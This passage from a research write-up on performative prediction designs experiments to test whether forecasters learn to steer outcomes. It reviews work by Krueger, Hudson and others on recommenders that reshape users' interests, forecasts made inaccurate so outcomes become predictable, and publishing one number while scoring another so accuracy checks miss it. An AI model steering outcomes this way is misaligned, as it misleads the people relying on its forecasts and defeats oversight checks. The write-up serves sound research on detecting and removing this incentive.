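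The correlation between the strength of influence and inaccuracy was only 0.31, and the location of the fixed point mattered more. An experiment that varies only the strength of influence could therefore miss much of what determines the incentive.

These figures come from an optimiser that knew the influence function exactly, so they show how far a perfect score-maximiser would stray, but not whether a trained model would behave like one. The method is still useful for building tests because it can generate hundreds of different worlds with known answers, and a result then need not depend on one convenient choice of slope.

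### Context

With a single film, a forecaster has only one number to learn, and even the smallest model can store it. To test capability, the environment needs context variables, which are features of each question that the forecaster sees before it answers. One might indicate the film's underlying appeal, and another the share of potential backers who read the website. The influence function becomes f(x, p), where x is the context. The experimenter can hold back some combinations of features for testing, to check whether the model has learned how influence works or has only memorised which reports scored well.

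ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* calls this arrangement "outcome performativity", because the prediction changes the outcome but not the features. It argues that practical research should focus on such cases, since institutions already act on predictions under known rules and can collect data on the results. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of school districts that direct help to students at risk of dropping out. By contrast, when loan applicants change their finances to get a better score from a bank's model, the features change too, and it becomes harder to say what the honest forecast would have been.

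Context can also make the no-influence control misleading. Suppose half the films have s = 0.8 and half have s = 0, and a feature marks which is which. A small model that can't use the feature has to give the same report for both. Its best single report is 80%, with an average loss of 0.232, compared with 0.24 for honest reporting. That model has responded to the incentive, but it makes the same 20-point error in the control, so the correction described above would cancel its steering completely. A larger model that could tell the films apart would report 100% when s = 0.8 and 60% when s = 0. Steering would then appear to emerge with scale, when the larger model had only gained the ability to restrict it to the films it can influence. To avoid this, the experimenter can train separate copies of each model, one with influence and one without.

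### One-shot and repeated forecasts

The experimenter also has to decide whether earlier forecasts affect how the environment responds to later ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that in the standard setting, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees its reward, but here the learner also sees the resulting data. For example, after a film reaches its target, the website can calculate how any other forecast would have scored on that outcome, but not whether the film would have succeeded after a different forecast.

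Weak influence can become strong if its effects carry over from one round to the next. Suppose the website forecasts the same campaign every week, with s = 0.3, and each week's true chance becomes the starting point for the next. If the site announces 100% every time, the true chance rises from 60% to 72%, then 80.4%, then 86.3%. Its expected loss is 0.28 in the first week, which is worse than the 0.24 from an honest forecast, but falls to 0.196 in the second and 0.137 in the third. A forecaster that minimized only the current week's loss would start by announcing 67.5%, while one that planned ahead would accept the higher loss in the first week. A first test should keep the rounds independent, so that its results don't mix the tendency to steer outcomes with the willingness to plan ahead.

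The experimenter should score the same number that people read. *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies institutions that show users one model and make decisions with another, and proves that separating the two can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it. In the film example with s = 0.3, a website could publish 100%, which raises the true chance to 72%, and submit 72% for scoring. This would lower its loss to 0.2016, an improvement 17 times as large as when the two numbers must match. The submitted forecast would equal the true chance, so an accuracy check would not reveal the problem.

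### Existing software

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also released *performativeGYM*, a free library from the University of Sussex's Predictive Analytics Lab (wearepal) for simulating environments that change in response to a model. Its documentation lists six ready-made scenarios. One uses a real dataset of consumer loans, and another involves setting prices for products whose demand falls as prices rise. The other four use artificial distributions that shift with the model's parameters.

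To add a scenario, the user supplies starting parameters, a loss function, a rule that keeps the parameters within their allowed range, and a function that generates data in response to the model. For the film, the parameter would be the announced probability, and the data would be a batch of successes and failures drawn with probability f(p). Setting the slope of f to zero would produce the control, in which the forecast has no influence. None of the six existing scenarios has this form. The loan scenario comes closest, but its applicants change their features, not their chance of repaying.

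Yes-or-no outcomes also restrict the choice of methods. Some of the library's algorithms calculate how each data point would move if the model changed slightly. This works for prices and demand, but a slight change in the forecast almost never turns a particular success into a failure, so the calculated effect is zero. The REINFORCE method avoids this problem by using the change in each outcome's probability. It is noisier, and ICLR Blogposts reports that it performed worse than the alternative in a pricing problem with 100 products.

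A more serious limitation for this test is that many of the library's methods require the shift function f as an input. Discovering how forecasts affect the world is one of the abilities that might grow with scale, and a learner that receives f doesn't need it. The forecasters under test should therefore have to learn from outcomes alone. The methods that require f are still useful for confirming that the score optimum matches the one derived algebraically. Oesterheld and colleagues' public Mathematica notebook allows the same check for their simulations.

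## Comparing learning algorithms

The result of a scaling test can depend on whether the training algorithm gives a forecast credit for its effect on the outcome. Suppose a researcher trains forecasters of five sizes on the crowdfunding example with a slope of 0.8, and all five end up announcing the honest 60%. This would suggest that scale doesn't produce steering. But with a different algorithm and the same films, backers and score, all five might have announced 100%, which would suggest that even small models steer. Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, work through the main cases in an essay on the Alignment Forum.

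### Treating the outcome as given

Because stop-gradient training treats the outcome y as fixed, it takes the Brier loss to change with p at the rate 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f(p)) over many outcomes. At a slope of 0.8, p − f(p) equals 0.2(p − 0.6), so with learning rate α the average update is

new p = p − 0.4α(p − 0.6).

Each update removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to 60%. With α = 0.1 that fraction is 4%, so a forecaster that starts at 90% reaches 75% after 17 updates and 64% after 50.

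In the no-influence control, each update removes 20% of the remaining distance, and the same forecaster is within a point of 60% after 17 updates. Strong influence therefore makes honest learning five times slower. A researcher who stopped both versions after 17 updates would find forecasts of 75% and 61% and calculate that the forecaster had captured about 23% of the influence gain, even after correcting for the control. If larger models learned faster, this false share would shrink with size, which could be mistaken for a decline in steering. Training should therefore continue until the forecasts stop changing.

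Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps lead to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is below one, even if it is steeply negative. But if the slope were −1.5, a forecaster that replaces its whole forecast with the latest observed frequency would overshoot further each time.

These results describe average updates, but a real forecaster learns from individual outcomes. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning from one outcome at a time also reaches the stable point if influence is weaker than a threshold set by the shape of the loss. For the Brier loss on a single announced probability, the threshold is again a slope of one. The paper also constructs cases above the threshold in which gradient descent never converges. Publishing a new forecast after every outcome and publishing one after a batch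 of outcomes both reach the stable point, but batches worked better in the paper's experiments when influence was strong.

Their proofs assume that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters, which is false for neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, require strong convexity only in the model's predictions, where it holds for the Brier loss. They prove that repeated retraining then settles on one set of stable predictions if the data don't respond too strongly to the predictions. They have since corrected some inaccuracies in the theorem. The film example meets the condition in their conference paper at a slope of 0.3 but not at 0.8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the calculation above, a forecaster that learns a single number still converges at 0.8.

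*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) needs much weaker assumptions because it considers all the models produced during training, not just the last one. If an algorithm's average regret approaches zero, then choosing one of its past models at random gives a stable forecaster. The individual models may keep changing, so an experimenter using this result should average over the models from the run instead of testing only the final one.

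Regret is how much worse a learner did than the best alternative, and it has two definitions in this literature. Treutlein and Hudson judge each alternative on the outcomes that actually happened, so a forecaster that announces 60% has no regret. Another definition uses the outcomes each alternative would have caused. The same forecaster then has a regret of 0.16 per round, because announcing 100% would have cut its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.08. An algorithm described as "no-regret" could therefore lead to either forecast.

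### Differentiating through the influence function

The full gradient also counts the change in the event's true probability. The expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and raising q changes it at the rate (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p. Raising p raises q at the rate s. Adding this effect to the earlier term gives

2(p − f(p)) + s(1 − 2p).

At a slope of 0.8 this equals −1.2(p − 0.467), so the update becomes

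new p = p + 1.2α(p − 0.467).

The forecast now moves away from 46.7% instead of toward 60%. With α = 0.1, its distance from 46.7% grows by 12% at each update. A forecaster that starts at 50% reaches 100% after 25 updates, and one that starts at 45% reaches 0% after 30. One that starts at the honest forecast of 60% immediately rises.

Both algorithms make the same first update when the forecast is exactly 50%, because that forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens. An untrained model may well start near 50%, so a very short run might not distinguish the two algorithms.

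A learner needs f to calculate this gradient. An experimenter can supply f in a simulation to show what a model would do if it didn't have to learn how its predictions affect outcomes. In practice, when predictions shift the data, the main response in supervised learning is to retrain the model, according to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). Retraining treats the latest outcomes as given, so if it converges, it reaches a fixed point rather than the score optimum.

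Even with the full gradient, an algorithm may not find the best forecast. In the film example, the loss curve has a single valley only when the slope is below 0.5. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier guarantees of reaching the optimum required a similar condition, that the curvature of the loss outweighs the shift in the data. For reinforcement learning in environments that respond to the policy, it proves that the objective is "gradient dominant", meaning any policy where the gradient is almost zero must be close to the best. The film example lacks this property at a slope of 0.8, because the gradient is zero at 46.7%, the worst forecast.

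### Learning from scores alone

Policy-gradient training doesn't require f, because the forecaster draws its reports at random and learns only from their scores. If the reports follow a narrow bell curve, the average update to the curve's centre equals the full gradient at that point. The forecaster therefore moves toward 100% or 0% from the same starting points as before, but much less smoothly, because each score depends on whether one film succeeds.

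The experimenter can keep this method but stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson point to "decoupled" gradients, a technique from work on human approval of an AI system's actions. In the film example, the forecaster would draw two reports independently from the same range. The website would publish one, and the experimenter would score the other on the resulting outcome and update the forecaster only on that score. The scored report would have no effect on the film, so the average update would lead back to 60%. This also avoids the problem with letting a forecaster choose separate numbers for publication and scoring, because the updates don't reinforce publishing a number that moves the outcome.

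An experimenter should publish each algorithm's update rule as well as its name, because names can mislead. For example, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe their methods as similar to policy gradients, although their methods converge to stable points.

A third way to learn from scores is to estimate the value of each report and choose the best. Suppose the forecaster can report only multiples of 10% and keeps a running average of its loss for each. At a slope of 0.8, the averages approach 0.12 for a report of 0%, 0.25 for 50%, 0.24 for 60% and 0.08 for 100%. The forecaster ends at 100% wherever it started, because it compares distant reports directly instead of moving between them in small steps.

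This works only if the forecaster tries each report often enough. Distinguishing the average losses of 100% and 0% by two standard errors takes about 450 trials of each report. At a slope of 0.3, distinguishing the best forecast of 67.5% from the honest 60% takes about 30,000 trials of each. A value-learner that kept giving the honest forecast under weak influence might have had too little data.

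### Selection around an honest learner

An outer loop that selects among learners can produce steering even when every learner uses stop-gradient training. Suppose developers try several learning rates and keep whichever learner has the lowest loss after ten updates. The first learner starts at 100% with a learning rate of 0.1 and falls to about 87%, where its expected loss is 0.155. The second starts at 100% with a rate of 0.001 and barely moves, so its loss is 0.081. The third has already reached the honest prediction of 60%, where its loss is 0.24. The developers keep the second learner because its loss is lowest, even though it has learned almost nothing. Treutlein and Hudson make the general point that a search over learning algorithms, judged by accumulated loss, favors algorithms that exploit their influence.

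Krueger and colleagues tested this experimentally, using population-based training as the outer loop. After each interval, it replaced the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, and then randomly changed the learning rates. The copies included the learners' parameters, so selection could act directly on what a learner predicted as well as on how it learned.

Their supervised test has two numbers to predict, both with an average of zero. A prediction above 0.5 for the second number removes all the random variation in the first number at the next step. The honest prediction is zero for both. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions lose 2 per step on average. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number loses 1.25 on that number and nothing on the first. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers, but the detailed description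 has them in this order.)

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and earns it a full point on the next step. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives a higher reward on the current step, but an agent that always defects receives −½ per step, while one that always cooperates receives 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with a policy gradient that counted only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

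With plain training, learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and large populations, they often failed, predicting above 0.5 in the supervised test or cooperating in the dilemma. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the dilemma. Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner for selection to copy, and with shorter intervals between selection steps. The researchers also varied how much immediate reward learners lost by cooperating, including versions where they lost none or gained some, to separate a real bias toward cooperation from poor optimisation.

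In both tests, the benefit of influence comes one step later, so a learner that considers only the current step misses it. In the film example, the benefit comes in the same round, so the policy gradient that passed the dilemma would steer there. Its pass is therefore little evidence about forecasts that affect their own outcome immediately.

### Why selection revealed the incentive

Agents may cooperate under population-based training partly because it evaluates learners over several steps, long enough for cooperation on one step to raise the reward on a later one. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also cooperated when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggested that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last step too, so it tends to receive the reward for that earlier cooperation when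 selection happens.

In one example, five cooperating agents each earn 0. One switches to defection, earns ½, and replaces another agent with a copy of itself. On the next step, the copy earns ½ because the agent it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −½ because of its earlier defection. The gain from defecting is brief, which helps cooperation persist in the population.

Two further experiments isolated the mechanisms. In one, the researchers used a policy gradient as the outer loop and trained it on the total reward over the interval. Agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as the longer-horizon explanation predicts. In the other, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, again with no weight on future rewards. The agent chose the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional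 random exploration. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, Q-learning failed in ten. Extending the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 did not eliminate the failures. The failures occurred only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its previous move counted as cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. Q-learning can therefore fail without an outer loop, but the rate of one in three applies only to that starting condition.

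### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step. When a learner cooperated, the next learner in that copy got the benefit, so cooperating no longer improved a learner's own chance of being selected.

This reduced failures to near the level of plain training in both tests, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The main exception was with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

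Context swapping wouldn't help in the single-round film example, because a forecaster that announces 100% gets its lower loss before any swap happens. Swapping could matter in the weekly version of the campaign. There, an inaccurate forecast in the first week makes later weeks easier to predict, but with swapping, a different forecaster would get that benefit.

### The news recommender

The same paper includes a less artificial simulation with ten types of user and ten types of news article. A neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units predicts which article a user will click, and that article goes at the top of the page. Users become more interested in whatever they see there. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much that article interests them. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by learning what users like, by changing what they like, or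 by keeping the users who are easiest to predict.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, using the same random seeds with and without population-based training, which selected recommenders by accuracy every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually collapsed to a single type of user. The pattern held in other settings as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and users left or joined faster than their interests changed. Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift. The researchers think it doesn't suit this environment, because the copies develop different audiences that need different recommendations.

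Krueger and colleagues plotted shift against accuracy and found the 60% threshold mentioned earlier. Selection produced more shift than plain training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They concluded that only relatively strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection revealed.

That conclusion holds only if accuracy measures skill, but the researchers measured accuracy while the users were changing. Suppose a recommender predicts 80% of clicks for one type of user and 50% for another. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 65%. If the second type leaves, its accuracy rises to 80%, although it has learned nothing. The shift may therefore have raised recommenders' accuracy above 60%, rather than becoming possible because their skill exceeded that level.

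Timing could also explain the result below 60%. Recommenders under selection improved faster, so they passed through low accuracies earlier, before their users had changed much. The 60% threshold is therefore weak evidence that steering requires capability, though the matched trials are good evidence that selection increased the overall shift. A better test would keep a frozen copy of the original users, measure each recommender's accuracy on them early in the run, and check whether that accuracy predicts how much the recommender later shifts its live users.

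### Building the incentive in, then removing it

Hudson trained forecasters to advise a decision maker who chooses among eight actions. Each action has eight possible outcomes, and eight variables describe the situation. A neural network with random weights sets the true probabilities. The forecaster predicts the outcomes of every action, and the decision maker, whose preferences are randomly generated, is more likely to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it prefers. Training minimised the log loss on the chosen action and ran the gradient through the decision, so each update accounted for the prediction's effect on the choice.

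Hudson compared this with zero-sum training, in which a forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus that of a rival. An easily predicted action helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains by steering the choice towards one. In the earlier example, two actions had success rates of 50% and 25%, and a lone forecaster improved its log score by reporting 20% for the better action, which got the worse one chosen. If a rival honestly reports 50% and the decision maker believes the more optimistic report for each action, the decision maker still chooses the better action. The dishonest forecaster then has an expected log score of −0.92 against its rival's −0.69, which gives it a zero-sum score of about −0.22.

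With ordinary scoring, the forecasters became the most accurate on the actions taken. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. Hudson attributes this to a compounding effect. When a forecast for an action is inaccurate, training discourages the decision maker from taking that action, and then discourages corrections that would make it more likely to be chosen. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept improving and the decision maker ended up better off.

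In a second experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to steer and tried three ways of removing the steering: blocking the gradient through the decision, zero-sum training against an identical frozen copy, and zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same network. Training against the identical copy worked about as well as blocking the gradient, as expected, since the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Training with two different predictions removed steering faster and more completely, but only its advantage over blocking the gradient was statistically significant. The reason for its better results is also uncertain. In the published paper, Hudson speculates that small disagreements reward the more accurate prediction for getting its action chosen, while an earlier version offered the explanation that training covered a wider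 range of actions.

The main comparison held up when Hudson changed the decision rule, replaced the log score with the Brier score, used more than two forecasters, or trained on historical data first. But these experiments don't vary model size, and they don't test whether steering emerges, because Hudson put the incentive directly into the gradient. They are most useful as a positive control, to confirm that a network can learn to steer in a given environment and that the measurements would detect it.

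If we use zero-sum scoring for the film, where the forecaster makes a single prediction instead of one for each action, the rival has to see the published forecast before making its own. Suppose the rival has instead already committed to 60%. The forecaster can publish 100%, move the true chance to 92%, and win because it misses by 8 points while the rival misses by 32. A rival that sees the forecast first can answer 92%, and the best the forecaster can do is tie by announcing the fixed point.

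### Work since 2025

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of either Krueger and colleagues' experiments or Hudson's. Recent work has mostly extended the theory. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives experimenters another scoring method to compare. It proposes scoring a forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the distribution the forecast induces, so that the forecaster gets no credit merely because the outcome is predictable.

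A simple way to remove the reward for predictability in a simulation is to draw two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, after each forecast and use (p − y₁)(p − y₂) as the loss. Its average is (p − f(p))², which is the inaccuracy part of the Brier loss without the unpredictability part. At a slope of 0.8, the average loss is zero for a forecast of 60% and 0.0064 for a forecast of 100%. A policy-gradient learner should therefore return to 60% even though it still receives credit for its influence. This test shows whether the reward for predictability caused the steering, but it can't be run on real events because they happen only once.

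### A minimum set of comparisons

The experimenter should train every model size with each of the methods below, both with influence and without it.

| Training method | Expected forecast at slope 0.8 | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | 60% | Ordinary error or slow learning as the cause of apparent steering elsewhere |
| Policy gradient | 100% or 0%, depending on the start | A model too weak to steer, or a reward too small to find |
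| Decoupled policy gradient | 60% | Noisy reinforcement learning as the cause of extreme forecasts |
| Outer loop that selects on score, with stop-gradient learners inside | Between 60% and an extreme, depending on the strength of selection | The belief that honest updates are enough to keep forecasts honest |
| The same outer loop, selecting at random | 60% on average | Copying and changed learning rates as the cause of a shift |

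The experiment rules out each explanation only if the method behaves as the table predicts. For example, if the policy-gradient forecaster stays at 60%, the experiment hasn't shown that its models could steer, so honest forecasts from the other methods are much weaker evidence. Adding a learner that estimates the value of each report would show whether the policy gradient was stuck or the reward was too hard to detect.

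If the budget allows only two methods, the policy gradient and its decoupled version give the cleanest comparison, because they use the same model, random reports and scoring rule and differ only in whether the scored report is the one people read. A gap between them that widens with model size would be evidence that larger models make more use of their influence when training rewards it. It wouldn't show that larger models steer outcomes without that reward. Testing that requires giving the stop-gradient models new questions where their forecasts can affect the outcome.

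## Controlling for exploration

If a forecaster has announced 60% for every film, about 60% of the films have reached their target, whether the slope of the influence function is 0, 0.3, 0.8 or −0.5, so its record contains no sign of its influence. It will probably keep announcing 60%, and its forecasts will be accurate. Someone who looked only at those forecasts would call the forecaster honest, but it may never have tried a report that would have revealed the reward for steering.

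This can also confound comparisons between model sizes. If larger models try a wider range of reports, more of these models will find the reward, and steering will increase with size even if size doesn't change what a model does once it finds the reward.

### How many outcomes a forecaster needs

Suppose a forecaster announces the fixed point for n films and the score optimum for another n, then compares the average Brier losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs about

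n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / Δ²

films for each report. Δ is the difference between the expected losses, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the loss on a single film. That loss is either (1 − p)² or p², and these differ by 1 − 2p, so its variance is q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)², where q is the film's true chance.

For the honest forecast of 60%, the variance is 0.24 × 0.04 = 0.0096. For the optimum of 67.5% at a slope of 0.3, it is 0.235 × 0.1225 = 0.0288. For the optimum of 100% at a slope of 0.8, it is 0.0736.

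| Slope | Reports compared | Difference in loss | Sum of variances | Outcomes per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% and 67.5% | 0.00225 | 0.0384 | about 59,500 |
| 0.8 | 60% and 100% | 0.16 | 0.0832 | about 26 |
| 0.8 | 55% and 65% | 0.016 | 0.0232 | about 710 |

The 59,500 is about twice the 30,000 given earlier because the earlier figure was for a gap of two standard errors, and a test would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. The formula uses a normal approximation that is rough for samples as small as 26, so it would be safer to plan for more. The last row shows that even under strong influence, a forecaster that explores narrowly, varying its reports only between 55% and 65%, needs 27 times as much data.

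Comparing scores is an inefficient way to learn about influence, though. At a slope of 0.3, announcing 0% gives a film a 42% chance and announcing 100% gives it a 72% chance. By the same statistical standard, 39 films at each extreme are enough to show that forecasts affect outcomes. With 1,000 films at each extreme, or 2,000 in total instead of 119,000, a forecaster that assumed the effect was linear could calculate a report that captured roughly four-fifths of the influence gain on average. A more capable model may well be better at this kind of inference, and a scaling test should preserve that advantage while removing differences in which reports the models happened to try.

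### Starting points and the width of exploration

At a slope of 0.8, a forecaster that has settled on the local optimum of 0% won't find a better report until it tries one above 93%. It will never do so if it varies its reports by only a few points, but it will do so about once in 150 films if it draws one report in ten at random from the whole scale.

Suppose a small model's forecasts average 44% before training and a large model's average 50%. The worst forecast, 46.7%, lies between them, so policy-gradient training with narrow exploration would move the small model to 0% and the large one to 100%. The small model would then get 75% of the influence gain and the large one 100%. Steering would appear to grow with scale by 25 percentage points, even though the models differed only in their average forecast before training, by six points.

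How widely a forecaster explores affects which starting points lead to 0% and which lead to 100%. Suppose the forecaster draws its reports from a bell curve of fixed width around its current average, and the experimenter changes any report below 0% or above 100% to the nearest limit. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average rises only if it starts above 46.7%. This threshold falls to about 45% with a standard deviation of 30 points, 39% with 50 points and 9% with 100 points. A wide curve puts many reports at both ends of the scale, so the forecaster in effect compares 0% with 100%, and 100% scores better. A forecaster that starts at 42% therefore ends at 0% with a standard deviation of 5 points and at 100% with 50 points.

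Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found a similar dependence in training that rewards a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model always collapsed onto one answer when exploration was weak and kept many when it was strong. At intermediate levels, the outcome depended on the starting probabilities. This reward differs from a forecasting score, but two of the results are relevant to matching exploration between models. First, raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, changed how fast the model collapsed but not whether it did. Second, under GRPO, a common training algorithm that divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers, a bonus for rare answers had to be two to three times as large if it was added after that division instead of before. Two training runs with the same bonus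 setting could therefore explore very differently.

### Does exploration change with model size?

Larger models often explore more, but the evidence is patchy. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 models choose among ten buttons with random payouts for 50 rounds. The model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of the buttons on average, while the models with 9 and 27 billion both tried 65%. When the models could not write out their reasoning before choosing, all three tried only about 25%, so written reasoning mattered more than size.

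The models also differed in how they failed to explore. When the history contained many repetitions of one button, the smallest model chose that button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest did so 14% of the time and tended to choose the most rewarding button it had already tried. In the film example, a small model that sees many 60% forecasts in its history might forecast 60% again because that number is common.

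*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on repeated attempts at the same puzzle. It reports that size helped most on the third attempt and little on the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse. The paper suggests that larger models may have spent early attempts gathering information, but success rates alone can't confirm that.

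Reinforcement learning can also change exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on a similar choice task. The 7-billion-parameter model got better at finding the best option, while the 3-billion-parameter model improved only when it received rewards or examples based on a teaching algorithm's choices. But training also made the larger model greedier. Before training, it always chose the best option at least once in the second half of a run. After training on a reward based on the quality of each choice, there were four runs out of 64 (6%) in which it never chose the best option in the second half. After training to match the teaching algorithm's choices, there were six (9%). These counts are small, but the failures were not visible in average performance.

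*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) showed that many policy-gradient algorithms narrow the range of answers a model tries. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that this narrowing can spread to questions the model has not yet solved. Training on ordinary forecasting questions might therefore narrow a model's reports on questions where its forecast affects the outcome, before the model has discovered that effect.

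Training settings also affect exploration. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept a 7-billion-parameter model from losing variety by raising from 0.2 to 0.28 the limit on how far an update can increase the probability of a choice. Less varied training data made the loss worse, so training on repeated questions about one film may do the same. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write code at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Lower temperatures made training more stable but produced worse code, while higher ones encouraged exploration but risked making the output too random.

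None of these studies varies model size and sampling settings together, and none involves forecasts that change outcomes. Exploration could therefore bias a forecasting experiment in either direction, and the experimenter has to measure it at every model size.

The wording of the task can also affect exploration, so every model should see scores in the same form. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that models explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive, even though the gaps between the options were the same. Showing a forecaster a score of −0.24 could therefore lead to more exploration than showing it 0.76, although both describe the same Brier loss.

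### Learning influence from recorded forecasts

Many forecasting services already keep records of what they announced and what happened. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when such records reveal the effect of the predictions. In their setting, as in the film example with context, a prediction affects only the outcome, not the features it is based on. They prove that if the prediction is a fixed function of those features, the records cannot reveal its effect without further assumptions.

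Suppose the website covers films of every kind. Each film has its own honest forecast h, and its true chance is h + s(p − h) when the site announces p. If the site always announces h, every forecast will be accurate. Even records of a million films, with forecasts from 10% to 90%, would fit equally well whether the forecasts had no effect (s = 0) or completely determined the outcome (s = 1). A learner can estimate s only if films of the same kind receive different forecasts.

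Random variation in the old forecasting rule solves the problem. If the rule had some chance of announcing 100% for a given kind of film, the records can be used to estimate how a forecast of 100% affects such films. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also describe two ways to learn the effect without randomness. One works when the prediction rule is more complex than the relationship between features and outcomes. The other uses predictions that take discrete values, so that almost identical cases can receive different predictions. Both assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add together. An experimenter who runs a simulation can randomise freely and doesn't need that assumption.

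The researchers tested these results on census data with simulated influence and 200,000 training records. When the recorded predictions came from a fixed linear rule, giving them to a learner as an extra input made it worse at predicting outcomes under a new rule. The learner had counted the features' effect as part of the predictions' effect. When the researchers added random noise to the recorded predictions, the learner did as well as one trained on data from the new rule.

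A small amount of noise was enough in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' experiment, but they had plenty of data. In the film example with a slope of 0.3, detecting the influence takes about 8,400 films if forecasts vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 78 if half the forecasts are 0% and half are 100%. When the researchers used 5,000 records, errors also grew as the new predictions moved further from the recorded ones. They recommend changing a live forecasting rule gradually. A simulation has no readers to protect, so its log can include extreme forecasts from the start.

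Results from a log may also not hold for people outside it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) proves limits on how well a model generalises when predictions change the sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. A film website that built its log from its most loyal readers might badly misjudge its influence on everyone else.

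### Giving every model the same experience

One control is to randomise reports equally at every model size. The model supplies a number, and the experimenter adds noise from the same distribution for all models, then publishes and scores the result. Replacing some of the model's reports with random ones works less well with policy gradients, because the experimenter has to weight each random report by how likely the model was to make it. A model that would almost never report 100% therefore learns almost nothing from rounds where the random report is 100%. A learner that estimates the value of each report doesn't have this problem.

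Making a model try every option first can also help. Of the methods Schmied and colleagues compared, this improved performance most, bringing the 27-billion-parameter model close to a standard exploration algorithm. They also gave a bonus for trying new buttons during training, which raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In a forecasting test, such a bonus would reward unusual reports, so the experimenter should remove it well before measuring steering.

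Another option is to adjust each model's temperature until the models' outputs are equally varied. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) matched a trained model to its untrained version by raising the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 on one set of maths problems. But this equalises variety in wording, and a model can word its reasoning differently each time while always forecasting 60%. Overall variety is also an unreliable measure of ability. One training method in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reduced it almost to zero early in training, but the models still solved 61% of a set of maths problems at 3 billion parameters and 71% at 7 billion.

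It is better to measure how much of the scale the reports themselves cover. The experimenter can divide the scale into ten bands and count how many films received a forecast in each. Schmied and colleagues counted a button as covered after one try, but here the sample-size formula should set the threshold, for example 26 films per band at a slope of 0.8.

A shared log controls for exploration more fully, because every model learns from the same films, forecasts and outcomes. But if the logged forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they average 50%, and at a slope of 0.8 only 52% of the films succeed. A stop-gradient forecaster trained on those outcomes would announce 52%, which would look like an error or a slight attempt at steering. Spreading the logged forecasts evenly from 20% to 100% fixes this, because the average forecast and the success rate are then both 60%.

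The experimenter cannot tell from a log whether a model would have discovered its influence unaided, so they should also run models that explore for themselves. Starting each model size with forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% shows how much the result depends on luck. At a slope of 0.8, a policy gradient with narrow exploration should move the forecasts that start at 10% and 30% to 0%, and the others to 100%.

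### Separating not knowing from not steering

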